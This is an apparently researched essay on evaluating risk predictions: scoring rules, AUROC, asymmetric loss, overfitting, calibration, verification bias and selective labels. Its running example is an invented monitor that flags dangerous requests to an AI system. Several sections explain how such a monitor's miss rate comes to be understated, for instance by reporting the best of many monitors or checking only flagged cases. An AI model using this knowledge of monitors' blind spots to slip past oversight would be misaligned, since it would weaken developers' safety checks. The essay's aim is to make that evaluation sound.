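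By the review's standards, the miss rate is improper on its own, because flagging every case reduces it to zero. The review accepts it as a description when the false alarm rate is reported with it. The review's recommendation of net benefit is not an independent endorsement, because Vickers, who helped invent decision curves, co-wrote it. But the ADNEX results support the recommendation, and readers can check them from the four counts.

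### A proper score implies a view of costs

A *scoring rule* is a formula for grading a predicted probability once the outcome is known. The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a dangerous case and 0 for a safe one. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is q, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the score is lowest when p = q. The Brier score is therefore *proper*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. *Log loss*, which is −log p for a dangerous case and −log(1 − p) for a safe one, is also proper.

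A proper score still weighs misses against false alarms. Any threshold t is the right one when the relative penalties are t for each false alarm and 1 − t for each miss. Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score is a weighted sum of these penalties over all thresholds. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) sets out this result, which Schervish studied in 1989, and *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea back to Shuford and colleagues in 1966.

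Different scores weight thresholds differently. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so half of its weight goes to thresholds above 50%, where a false alarm is worse than a miss, and only a tenth goes to thresholds below 10%. Log loss weights each threshold by 1 / (t(1 − t)), which puts much more weight near 0 and 1. The range from 0.01% to 0.1% gets about as much weight as the range from 0.1% to 1%. This makes log loss more sensitive than the Brier score to errors about rare dangers, but it still gives a 99% threshold the same weight as a 1% threshold. Two proper scores can therefore rank the same forecasts differently, which *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* notes is not unusual.

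Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) show in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* how the equal weighting can give the more dangerous model a better score. They start with a calibrated model of a disease that affects 20% of patients, then shift its predictions up or down by the same amount on the log-odds scale. All three versions have an AUROC of 0.75.

| Version | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% |
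|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.139 | 0.160 | 0.124 |
| Risks too high | 0.171 | 0.158 | 0.116 |
| Risks too low | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.099 |
| Treat everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0.111 |

The faulty version that underestimates risk has a better Brier score than the one that overestimates it. But if missing the disease is 9 or 19 times as bad as unnecessary treatment, the version that underestimates risk does more harm. It is even worse than treating everyone, the policy with by far the worst Brier score.

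Assel and colleagues accept that the Brier score measures the general quality of predictions, and they have used it themselves in the early stages of building models. They object to using it to decide whether doctors should adopt a model. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) addresses this objection with versions of the Brier score and log loss that average only over a plausible range of cost ratios.

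Which of models A and B scores better depends on the range of thresholds. If a flag counts as a probability of 1 and a clearance as 0, the Brier score, which averages over all thresholds, equals the error rate. B does much better on this measure, with 0.065 against 0.185 for A. Over thresholds from 1% to 10%, however, A does better, with an average loss of 0.015 against 0.021 for B. Over 5% to 20%, B does better again, with 0.023 against 0.027 for A. A bounded score suits an operator who can name a range of acceptable trade-offs but not an exact ratio, provided they choose the range before seeing the results.

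### Is AUROC misleading when danger is rare?

Several researchers have advised against using AUROC for rare events. Van Calster and colleagues summarise the criticism: AUROC doesn't account for how harmful each kind of error is, or for how hard it is to achieve acceptable precision and recall together. For example, the invented monitor, with its single cut-off, has an AUROC of 0.97, yet 99% of its flags are false alarms.

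The AUROC also includes many thresholds that no operator would use. If reviewers can handle a false alarm rate of at most 1%, only the part of the ROC curve up to that rate is relevant, and it contributes at most 0.01 to the AUROC. Two monitors could both score 0.97 even if one misses 5% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate and the other misses half.

Van Calster and colleagues disagree with critics who often recommend replacing AUROC with AUPRC. They argue that AUROC isn't misleading, because it is meant to measure ranking, not the harm errors cause. They add that an event's rarity can't be used to represent the harm from an error, because rarity is a property of the population and the harm depends on the decision. In their view, AUPRC has no clear interpretation, and it ignores true negatives. It also changes with prevalence. If the share of dangerous requests rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1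 in 100, the invented monitor's precision would rise from 0.9% to 49%, even though the monitor would be no better at telling dangerous requests from safe ones.

The defence correctly describes what AUROC measures, but a high value doesn't make a monitor usable, as the critics argue. AUPRC doesn't show whether a monitor is usable either, because it also averages over thresholds without weighing the harm of a miss against that of a false alarm. An operator would learn more from the miss rate at the highest false alarm rate the reviewers can handle, together with the net benefit.

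A *partial AUROC* covers only the part of the curve above some minimum sensitivity or specificity. Van Calster and colleagues object to this minimum for the same reason they object to a fixed ceiling on the miss rate. Their objection is weaker when the number of reviewers on duty sets the limit. They make no claims about tasks where true negatives are hard to define, such as finding lesions in a scan. The same difficulty may arise when a monitor searches a long record of an AI agent's actions for harmful steps, since there may be no natural way to count the safe passages.

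### When the prediction is a quantity

A forecast of how many dangerous requests per million will get past a monitor can be too low or too high by any amount. Suppose each unit of under-prediction costs u and each unit of over-prediction costs o. Raising the forecast slightly saves u per unit if the true value is above it and costs o per unit if the true value is below it. If F is the probability that the true value is at or below the forecast, the expected saving and the expected cost balance when

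u × (1 − F) = o × F, or F = u / (u + o).

If under-prediction is nine times as harmful as over-prediction, F is 9/10, so the best forecast is the 90th percentile, which the true value has a 90% chance of not exceeding. If both errors were equally harmful, the best forecast would be the median.

For example, suppose a developer believes that the number of missed requests per million is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20. A forecast of 10 would be right on average, but its expected loss is 25, counting each unit of over-prediction as 1 and each unit of under-prediction as 9. A forecast of 18, the 90th percentile, has an expected loss of only 9. It is too high nine times out of ten, and by 8 on average, but this bias is justified because the occasional under-prediction is so harmful. The developer should label the forecast as a 90th percentile and publish the median beside it. Otherwise,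 a later user may take 18 for a central estimate and add a second safety margin.

The same rule applies when the forecast decides whether a system launches. If wrongly launching is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing, then under the threshold formula the developer should refuse when there is at least a 10% chance that the true rate is over the limit. This is the same as refusing when the forecast's 90th percentile is over the limit. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) generalizes this connection by showing that every score suited to forecasting a percentile is a mixture of elementary scores, each of which penalizes only forecasts on the wrong side of one limit. The straight-line penalties used here weight all limits equally. A developer who cares about only one limit, such as 10 missed requests per million, could use the score for that limit alone, but that score would not reveal a large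 error that didn't cross the limit.

Penalties don't have to grow in proportion to the error. In a score widely used for predicting the remaining life of NASA's simulated jet engines, a prediction that is d flight cycles too long incurs a penalty of e^(d/10) − 1, and one that is d cycles too short incurs e^(d/13) − 1. Overestimates are more dangerous because the engine may fail before anyone services it. The penalty for a 20-cycle error is 6.4 for an overestimate and 3.7 for an underestimate, and at 50 cycles the penalties are 147 and 46. Because the penalty grows faster than the error, the best prediction is no longer a fixed percentile. A single engine predicted to last 100 cycles too long would add as much to the total as more than 3,000 engines that were each 20 cycles too long, so the total is a poor measure of typical performance.

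### Report the direction of the errors

The usual measures of error in numerical forecasts, such as the mean absolute error and the mean squared error, ignore whether a forecast was too high or too low. The table below compares two invented forecasters over five deployments. Each error is the forecast minus the true rate, in missed requests per million, so a negative number means the forecast was too low.

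| | Forecaster X | Forecaster Y |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | −6, −5, −4, −3, +2 | +6, +5, +4, +3, −2 |
| Mean absolute error | 4 | 4 |
| Mean signed error | −3.2 | +3.2 |
| Share of forecasts too low | 80% | 20% |
| Worst under-prediction | 6 | 2 |
| Average cost, with under-prediction nine times as bad | 32.8 | 7.2 |

The forecasters have the same absolute error, but X's errors do more than four times as much harm. Any symmetric measure has this weakness, including the one OpenAI uses for its forecasts of how often its models will misbehave.

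Developers should report the mean signed error, the share of forecasts that were too low and the size of the worst under-prediction. The mean signed error isn't enough because four forecasts that are 5 too high and one that is 20 too low have a mean error of zero. About half of forecasts should be too low if they are meant to be medians, and about one in ten if they are meant to be 90th percentiles. If the truth exceeds a supposed 90th percentile in 30% of a long series of deployments, the forecasts are too low for a 90th percentile, even if they exceed the truth on average.

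When rates vary widely between deployments, evaluators should also report errors as ratios. A forecast of 1 per million against a true rate of 10 and a forecast of 91 against a true rate of 100 are both too low by 9, but the first is wrong by a factor of ten.

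## Expect a close fit to training data to under-predict risk

Forecaster X's forecasts were too low for four deployments out of five. A common cause of such errors is judging risk from the same data used to build the model. A flexible model fits both the real relationship between inputs and outcomes and the chance features of its training cases, such as a noisy measurement or a run of luck. This makes the model look more accurate than it is, because new cases have different chance features.

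A close fit to training data leads developers to underestimate risk when they use it to set a safety margin, choose the option that looks least risky, or decide which cases are improbable enough to clear. The fit doesn't by itself make predictions too low.

### Margins set from training errors are too narrow

Suppose a developer predicts how many harmful actions an AI agent will take per thousand tasks by fitting a linear regression with p parameters to n test runs. Each outcome equals the correct linear prediction plus random noise with variance s².

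Over the n training cases, the squared noise adds up to about ns². Least squares chooses the parameters that bring the predictions as close as possible to the outcomes, and on average this absorbs ps² of the noise. The residuals, which are the differences between outcomes and predictions, contain the remaining (n − p)s². The mean squared error in training is therefore

**s²(1 − p/n).**

*Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) derives this in a few lines of matrix algebra. But the absorbed noise is now part of the predictions. If the same inputs produced a fresh set of outcomes, the fresh noise would add up to ns² and the absorbed noise would contribute another ps², for a mean squared error of

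**s²(1 + p/n).**

The difference, 2s²p/n, is the *optimism* of the training error. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) also gives a formula that isn't limited to linear regression, in which optimism is 2/n times the sum of the covariances between each training outcome and the model's prediction for it. The more closely predictions follow their own training outcomes, the more the training error understates the model's error on new outcomes.

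New cases usually have new inputs too, and errors in the parameters increase prediction error more at new inputs than at the training inputs. Rosset and Tibshirani show that, for normally distributed inputs, this adds s² × (p/n) × (p + 1)/(n − p − 1) to the expected squared error. When p and n are large, the total expected squared error is close to s²/(1 − p/n).

Suppose the developer adds a margin to each prediction, just wide enough that 5% of the training residuals exceed it. The table shows the results for 100 training cases. Errors are given in multiples of s², and each range in the last column goes from the figure for old inputs to the figure for new ones.

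| Parameters | Training error | New outcomes, old inputs | New outcomes, new inputs | Outcomes above the "5%" margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 10–11% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.02 | 17–21% |

With 50 parameters, the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.71s, so the margin is 1.645 × 0.71s, or 1.16s. Errors on new outcomes have a standard deviation of at least 1.22s, and about 17% of them exceed the margin. (These percentages assume normal noise and treat all cases as equally hard to predict.)

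The usual textbook correction divides the sum of squared residuals by n − p instead of n. This recovers s² but leaves out the noise in the predictions, so with 50 parameters 9% to 12% of new outcomes would still exceed the margin. *Leave-one-out cross-validation* does better because it predicts each case from a model fitted to all the others. For linear regression, the resulting error equals the ordinary residual divided by 1 − h, where h measures how strongly the case influences its own prediction. The average h is p/n, so with 50 parameters the division roughly doubles the residuals and raises their mean square from 0.5s² to about 2s², close to the true mean squared error for new inputs.

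New outcomes fall above and below the central predictions equally often, so the gap in squared error does not mean those predictions are too low. The gap leads people to under-predict risk only when they treat the prediction plus a margin as an upper limit, because outcomes then exceed that limit more often than they should.

### Fitting the upper limit directly

The developer could skip the residuals and fit a high percentile directly, for example by training the model with the nine-to-one penalty that makes the 90th percentile the best forecast. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, proved that the fitted limit is still too low, even when the true percentile is a linear function of the inputs and there are many more cases than parameters. If the developer asks for a limit that covers a share α of outcomes, the limit actually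 covers about

α − (α − ½) × d/n,

where d is the number of inputs. With ten training cases per input, a supposed 90th percentile covers about 86% of new outcomes, so the truth exceeds it 14% of the time instead of 10%.

Errors in the parameters put the limit too high for some cases and too low for others. Outcomes are more crowded just below a high percentile than just above it, so lowering the limit puts more outcomes above it than raising it by the same amount removes. For a standard normal outcome, the 90th percentile is 1.28. If the limit is 0.5 too low for half the cases and 0.5 too high for the rest, outcomes exceed it 22% of the time in the first half and 4% in the second. The average is about 13% instead of the intended 10%, even though the errors in the limit cancel out.

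More flexible models under-predict more. Bai and colleagues fitted 90th percentiles to six real datasets on subjects such as crime, bicycle hire and medical spending. Linear models covered 89% to 90% of the test outcomes, neural networks with 64 units per layer covered 76% to 89%, and wide networks with 512 units per layer covered 63% to 88%. Coverage was lowest on the crime data, which had 1,599 training cases with 100 inputs each. There, 37% of test outcomes exceeded the wide network's predicted limit, when only 10% should have. When the researchers froze the wide network's inner layers and trained only the last one, coverage rose to between 88% and 90%.

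In the extreme case, a model has enough parameters to pass through every training outcome, so its "upper limit" is a copy of the outcomes it has seen. For linear models with symmetric noise, Bai and colleagues show that such a limit covers about half of new outcomes, whatever percentile the developer chose.

### The lowest estimated risk is too low

Finance offers an example of what happens when people choose an option because its estimated risk is low. An investor who wants the steadiest mix of shares has to use past returns to estimate how much each share varies and how the shares move together. The *minimum-variance portfolio* is the mix with the lowest estimated variance. Here, a portfolio's risk means the standard deviation of its returns.

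For any mix chosen without looking at the data, the estimated variance is right on average. That includes the mix that is truly the steadiest, so its estimate averages out at the true minimum. But the investor picks the mix with the lowest estimate of all, which can't be higher than the estimate for the truly steadiest mix and is usually lower. Meanwhile the true variance of the investor's mix can't be below the true minimum. On average, therefore,

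**estimated risk of the chosen mix ≤ lowest achievable risk ≤ true risk of the chosen mix.**

*Financial Applications of Random Matrix Theory* (Bouchaud and Potters, 2009) reports the same ordering for large portfolios and attributes it to optimisation fitting the particular noise in the data.

The size of the gap follows from the regression results. A minimum-risk portfolio can be built by putting all the money in one share, then using the other shares to cancel as much of its movement as possible. The portfolio's return is then the residual of a regression with one parameter for each of the other shares. If q is the number of shares divided by the number of observations, the training formula gives an estimated variance of 1 − q times the true minimum, and the formula for new inputs gives a true variance of 1/(1 − q) times that minimum. Risk is the square root of variance, so the estimated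 risk is √(1 − q) times the lowest achievable risk, and the realised risk is 1/√(1 − q) times it. At q = 0.5 these multiples are 0.71 and 1.41, so the realised risk is twice the estimate.

Pafka and Kondor (2002), in *Noisy Covariance Matrices and Portfolio Optimization II*, obtained the same formulas from random matrix theory and checked them on simulated returns. In this table, 1 is the lowest achievable risk:

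| Shares | Observations | q | Predicted risk | Realised risk | Realised ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3,000 | 0.17 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.49 |
| 500 | 750 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 1.74 | 3.00 |

They also compared the theory with an earlier study of real returns on 406 assets over 654 observations. The theory predicts realised risk of 2.6 times the forecast, and in the data it was about 3 times.

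Real markets also change, which can widen the gap between forecast and realised risk. Pafka and Kondor separated the two effects using daily returns on 400 American shares from 1991 to 1996, divided into four groups of 100. When they chose portfolios using the first 600 days and measured risk over the next 600, realised risk was 1.36 times the forecast, against about 1.2 in theory. Swapping the two periods gave 1.44, so a general rise in volatility does not explain the excess. When they chose portfolios using every other day and measured risk on the remaining days, the ratio fell to 1.22. Fitting noise therefore seems to make realised risk about 20% higher than forecast, and changes in volatility over time seem to account for most of the remaining excess.

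The bias disappears when the choice doesn't depend on the data. For a portfolio split equally among 100 shares, the risk estimated from only 100 observations averaged 1.00 times the true risk.

The chosen portfolio is often still a reasonable one. *Noisy Covariance Matrices and Portfolio Optimization* (Pafka and Kondor, 2001) found that its true risk was typically only 5% to 15% above the lowest achievable, even though some shares had twice their ideal weight and others had none. Risk changes slowly near its minimum, so a portfolio with the wrong weights can be only slightly riskier than the best one. As noise increases, the forecast therefore becomes unreliable before the choice of portfolio does. With 406 shares and 1,309 observations, noise made the portfolio about 20% riskier than the best one, but by the formula its realised risk would be 45% above the forecast. At q = 0.67 the choice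 is poor too, because the portfolio is 73% riskier than the best one.

AI developers face the same problem when they compare several monitors and report the best one's score. Suppose a developer tests 20 monitors on the same 100 attacks, and each has a true miss rate of 10%. If the monitors make their mistakes independently, the best one will miss about 5 attacks on average. Choosing that monitor does no harm because all 20 are equally good, but reporting a miss rate of 5% understates the true rate by half. Testing the chosen monitor on fresh attacks would give an unbiased estimate.

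### Overfitted probabilities are too extreme

*Overfitting* means fitting chance patterns in the training data so closely that predictions on new cases get worse. If the model outputs probabilities, overfitting typically makes them too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024), a review of models that predict complications of surgery, gives the example of a model that predicts a risk near 0% for a group of patients when 25% of them have the outcome, and near 100% for another group when only 75% do.

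A model's score reflects both real danger and accidents in the training data. Both help to separate dangerous cases from safe ones in the training data, but on new cases the accidental part is unrelated to danger and still pushes some scores up and others down. A very low score on a new case therefore reflects some luck as well as safety.

The *calibration slope* measures this excess spread. It is the b in

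log-odds of the true risk = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk,

where the odds of a probability P are P/(1 − P). With perfect calibration, a is 0 and b is 1. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, explain that a slope below 1 suggests predictions that are too extreme and a slope above 1 suggests predictions that are too moderate. If the accidental part of the score varies as much as the real part and is unrelated to it, about half of each score's distance from the average is accident, and the slope is roughly 0.5.

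With a slope of 0.5 and a = 0, the true odds are the square root of the predicted odds:

| Predicted risk | True risk |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 99% | 91% |

For a predicted risk of 1%, for example, the odds are 1 to 99. The square root of those odds is about 1 to 10, which is a risk of 9%. A case predicted at 90% when its true risk is 75% still gets flagged at any sensible threshold for a serious danger, but a case predicted at 1% when its true risk is 9% may be cleared when it should have been flagged. To clear only cases with a true risk below 1%, an operator would have to lower the threshold on this model's predictions to 0.01%.

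Setting a = 0 makes the predicted and true risks match at 50%, which is unlikely when danger is rare. If a model's average prediction is right, they will usually match at a much lower risk. If they match at 10% and the slope is still 0.5, a predicted risk of 1% corresponds to a true risk of about 3%. The model still under-predicts the risk, but by less than when a = 0.

The cleared cases as a group then contain more danger than predicted, wherever the threshold lies. If the threshold is below the crossing point, every cleared case has a prediction that is too low. If it is above, every flagged case has a prediction that is too high, and since the overall average is right, the predictions for the cleared cases must be too low on average. Some cases will still be flagged unnecessarily. With a crossing point of 10% and a threshold of 20%, for example, a case predicted at 22% has a true risk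 of about 15%. But adding up the model's probabilities for the cleared cases will underestimate how much danger was missed.

### Four COVID-19 models on new patients

*Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission in patients* (Damen, Arshi and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on 11,338 people in hospital with COVID-19 in nine low- and middle-income countries. Three models predicted death and the fourth predicted admission to intensive care. Researchers in Britain and China had built the models from small samples early in the pandemic.

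| Model | Events in development data | Calibration slope (95% interval) | Observed ÷ predicted events (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berzuini (death) | 110 of 392 patients | 0.85 (0.68–1.02) | 0.74 (0.37–1.46) |
| Zhang (death) | 30 of 769 | 0.79 (0.64–0.95) | 4.36 (3.08–6.17) |
| Wang (death) | 19 of 296 | 0.55 (0.46–0.64) | 1.32 (0.82–2.12) |
| Zhou (intensive care) | 68 of 763 | 0.37 (0.31–0.43) | 0.69 (0.46–1.04) |

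All four slopes were below 1, although the interval for the Berzuini model just included 1. The models still ranked patients fairly well, with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.84.

The overall direction of the errors was much less consistent. The Zhang model predicted fewer than a quarter of the deaths that occurred, and its predictions were too low across their whole range. The Berzuini and Zhou models predicted too many events on average, though chance or differences between countries could explain either result. So even a model's low predictions can be too high when its slope is below 1, if the model over-predicts enough overall.

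Damen and colleagues compare their results for the Wang model with another validation, on 46,914 patients in 18 countries. The slope there was 0.50, close to their 0.55, but the model over-predicted deaths instead of under-predicting them. One would expect this if the excessive spread in the predictions came mostly from how the researchers built the model, while whether it predicted too many or too few deaths overall depended on the patients in each validation.

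Overfitting is a likely cause of the low slopes but not the only possible one. The patients had a median age of 43, compared with 71 in the Berzuini data and 61 in the Zhang data, and treatment differed between countries. For the Zhou model, which had the lowest slope, 52% of the patients had no record of whether they entered intensive care, so the researchers had to fill in the missing outcomes statistically. The four models are also a small share of 144 candidates, most of which were excluded because they needed measurements, such as blood tests, that the hospitals had not recorded.

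A developer can check for overfitting before any new patients arrive. In their 2019 article, Van Calster and colleagues recommend estimating the slope during internal validation, which uses methods such as cross-validation on the development data. Multiplying the log-odds by the estimated slope and adjusting the average makes the predictions less extreme. Internal validation can't show whether predictions will be right on average elsewhere, because the average prediction matches the event rate in the data used to build the model. Checking the full calibration curve on new cases takes more data, and Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without. For a monitor of rare misuse, the 200 dangerous cases will be hard to collect.

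### When the pattern weakens or reverses

A large generalisation gap does not show whether a classifier makes more misses or more false alarms. If a monitor classifies every training request correctly but 5% of new ones wrongly, those errors could be mostly misses, mostly false alarms or an even mix. The balance depends on factors such as whether the training data included any rare dangers.

Models can also come to over-predict risk as they age. Bedford and colleagues describe how changes in patients and surgical practice led EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of death from heart surgery, to predict more than twice as many deaths as occurred. A developer who assumed that every old model under-predicts would have corrected this one in the wrong direction.

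*Regularisation* reduces overfitting by limiting a model's complexity. Ridge regression, for instance, penalises large coefficients, which pulls predictions towards the average. If the penalty is too strong, the predictions become too moderate and the slope rises above 1. Low risks are then overestimated, which errs on the safe side. But high risks are underestimated, which can be dangerous if the threshold is also high. With a slope of 2 and a crossing point of 10%, a case with a true risk of 31% gets a prediction of about 18%, so it falls below a 20% threshold and isn't flagged.

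Even with a strong ridge penalty, training error still underestimates, on average, the error on new outcomes at the same inputs. In Rosset and Tibshirani's formula, this optimism shrinks towards zero as each prediction depends less on its own training outcome, but it stays positive. The developer therefore still can't set a margin from the training residuals, even if a similarly penalised model would give probabilities that are too cautious.

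Large neural networks can fit every training case exactly and still predict new cases well, whereas the regression formula for new inputs gives an error that grows without limit as p approaches n. A network's parameter count is therefore a poor guide to its errors on new cases, and so are its training residuals, which are all zero when the fit is exact.

*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) suggests directly measuring how much calibration worsens between training data and new data. In its experiments, networks were often very well calibrated on their training data throughout training, and their calibration worsened on new data by no more than the ordinary generalisation gap, the drop in performance from training data to new data. A network that performs almost as well on new cases should therefore be almost as well calibrated on them. This pattern is empirical, and the paper leaves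 open exactly when it holds.

A small average calibration error can hide dangerous mistakes. The same paper points out that if a network with more than enough parameters were trained on log loss forever, its calibration error on new cases would end up equal to its error rate. Such a network gives every case a probability close to 0 or 1. If it misclassifies 2% of new requests, its expected calibration error looks excellent at only 0.02, but it gave every danger it missed a predicted risk of almost zero.

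Recent image classifiers often err in the opposite direction on familiar data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer designs with three older ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The older networks tended to be overconfident, meaning that they were right less often than their probabilities implied, while the newer ones were underconfident. ConvNeXt, one of the newer designs, was more accurate than the older Vision Transformer (86.2% of images correct, against 81.8%) but less well calibrated (an expected calibration error of 0.094, against 0.038). A developer who assumed that ConvNeXt was overconfident and corrected for it would have made its calibration worse.

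Temperature scaling, a correction that divides all of a network's raw scores by one constant, cut ConvNeXt's calibration error to 0.016. For a model with two classes, temperature scaling is the same as correcting the calibration slope. But the benefit depended on the new images resembling the old ones. Blur, noise and other corruptions pushed the networks towards overconfidence. The newer designs' initial underconfidence partly offset this, but temperature scaling removed that protection. On the most heavily corrupted images, it left EVA, another of the newer designs, with a calibration error 0.034 higher than it had without correction.

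The ImageNet results did not fully hold even for other images. On four sets of medical images, the type of network mattered more than its generation, and convolutional networks, old or new, were better calibrated than transformers. Hekler and colleagues did not test language models, so their results are weak evidence of whether a monitor built on one will be too confident or too cautious. The monitor's developer has to measure the slope on labelled requests not used in training.

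## Find what pushes errors towards missed danger

Testing a monitor on requests kept out of training prevents overfitting from making it look better than it is. The measured risk can still be too low, depending on which cases reached the test, which of those were labelled, how hard the testers tried, and how people behave once the monitor is in use. Each of these can also make it too high.

### Rare dangers that the test never drew

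Suppose one kind of dangerous request makes up 1 in 1,000 of all requests to an AI system, and its monitor always clears that kind. The developer tests the monitor on 500 requests drawn at random from real use. Each request has a 99.9% chance of being something else, so the chance that the test contains no examples of that kind is 0.999^500, or 61%. Over a million requests, the monitor will clear about 1,000 of that kind.

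The test still gives an *unbiased* estimate of how common these requests are, meaning that the average over many such tests would be correct. But most individual tests give a figure that is too low:

| Examples among 500 cases | Chance | Estimated share of use (true share 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 0 |
| One | 30% | 0.2% |
| Two or more | 9% | 0.4% or more |

Tests that find an example overestimate the share by at least a factor of two, which offsets the underestimates from the larger number of tests that find none. A developer who runs only one test gets only one of the results in the table, usually the one in the first row. If a kind of request makes up 1 in 10,000 requests, the estimate is zero in 95% of tests and at least 20 times too high in the rest.

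The lopsidedness fades when many rare dangers add up to a common one. If there are 50 kinds of danger, each making up 1 in 1,000 requests, then 5% of requests are dangerous, and a test of 500 requests will contain about 25 of them. The estimate of the total is about as likely to be too high as too low. But around 30 of the 50 kinds will be absent from the test. If the developer fixes every weakness the test reveals and reruns the same test, the new miss rate will be too low, because the fixes may not help with the absent kinds.

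A developer can estimate how much of real use consists of kinds of case the test never drew by sorting the test cases into kinds, counting the kinds that appear exactly once, and dividing by the number of cases. This is called the Good–Turing estimate. In the example with 50 kinds, about 15 would appear once among the 500 cases, which gives 3% and matches the true share of the missing kinds. The estimate depends on how finely the developer divides the cases, and if the test includes safe kinds too, it can't show whether the unseen kinds are dangerous.

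A test can also contain too many rare dangers, because developers often collect examples of them on purpose. If 50 of the 500 cases were of the kind that the monitor always clears, missed dangers would make up 10% of the test but only 0.1% of real use. The developer has to weight the cases by how common they are in use before quoting an overall rate.

### Labels that exist only for flagged cases

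Suppose a monitor flags 80 of 100 dangerous requests, and reviewers check only flagged requests. The reviewers find only the 80 dangerous requests the monitor caught, so its measured sensitivity (the share of dangerous requests it catches) is 100%, although its true sensitivity is 80%. If the monitor had caught only 10 of the 100, its measured sensitivity would still be 100%.

Medical researchers call this *verification bias*, because doctors mostly verify positive test results. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with an invented study of 500 patients scanned for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 patients, and biopsies of 75 of them find 50 cancers. It looks normal in the other 400, and biopsies of 40 of them find 5 cancers. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan missed 5 of 55 cancers,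 or 9%.

The usual correction, which Begg and Greenes proposed, assumes that patients without a biopsy have cancer as often as biopsied patients with the same scan result. That gives 50/75 × 100, or 67 cancers, among the abnormal scans and 5/40 × 400, or 50 cancers, among the normal ones. The miss rate rises to 50 in 117, or 43%. The false alarm rate falls from 42% to 9%, because the biopsied group also contained too few healthy patients with normal scans.

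Verification bias is common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review in which Greenes and Begg found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. Another review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

PSA, the blood marker for prostate cancer, shows how large the hidden miss rate can be. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy only when a man's PSA is above a limit such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. Rinaa Punglia and colleagues studied 6,691 men, of whom 705 (11%) had a biopsy, and corrected for the missing biopsies. According to PBS (2003), they found that the test missed 82% of tumours in men under 60 and 65% in older men.

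Even the corrected figures can change a lot with only a few cases. Punglia and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.86 for men under 60, and Cronin and Vickers deduce that the data contained no known cancers among those men with a PSA below 0.9. They estimate that finding one would have cut the AUROC to about 0.78. In the scan example, the corrected miss rate is 43% with 5 cancers among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans, but it would be 23% with 2, 13% with 1 and zero with none.

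Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 patients in which 10% had a biopsy, mostly those with high test results. The corrected AUROC averaged 0.758, close to the true 0.750, but 95% of the estimates fell between 0.577 and 0.860. At a cut-off that cleared the lowest fifth of patients, 83% of the studies contained no known misses, so their corrected miss rate would be zero. The simulation's settings imply a true miss rate of about 4%, and a single known miss would have raised the estimate to around 20%. As with the rare request, the estimate is usually too low and occasionally far too high.

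The correction is much more stable when researchers have found many misses. In a heart-scan study of 14,273 patients with 32 known misses, Cronin and Vickers estimate that the corrected sensitivity of 65% would rise only to 68% if there had been 25 known misses, and fall only to 62% if there had been 40.

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) analyses a prostate screening study at the other extreme, where only one of the 221 men who were negative on all three screening tests had a biopsy. Begg and Greenes's formula can therefore give only two estimates of the number of cancers among the other 220 men, 0 or 220, depending on that one man's result. The correction barely changed the tests' sensitivity, as expected if his biopsy was clear, but one clear biopsy is very weak evidence about 220 other men. Day and colleagues repeat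 the standard advice to verify a random share of people with negative results. The equivalent for a monitor is to audit a random share of the requests it clears.

The audit of cleared cases has to be as thorough as the checks on flagged cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look better on both kinds of error. In one study of lung scans, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results, but only 57 of them got the reference test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, researchers relied on seeing no evidence of a clot afterwards. A similar bias would arise if experts studied a monitor's flagged requests while a cheap model skimmed the cleared ones.

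#### When the decision prevents the outcome

A biopsy can still be done after a negative test, but some decisions make the missing label impossible to recover. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where researchers can see whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge released them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general difficulty that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve.

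Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with identical written records, jails the 40 who seem riskiest in court and releases the other 60. If 10% of the released defendants fail to return and 30% of the jailed ones would have done the same, the true rate for the group is 18%. A model trained on the released defendants' records predicts 10%, and testing it on other released defendants would seem to confirm that figure. If the judge had instead jailed those who were more likely to return, the prediction would be too high.

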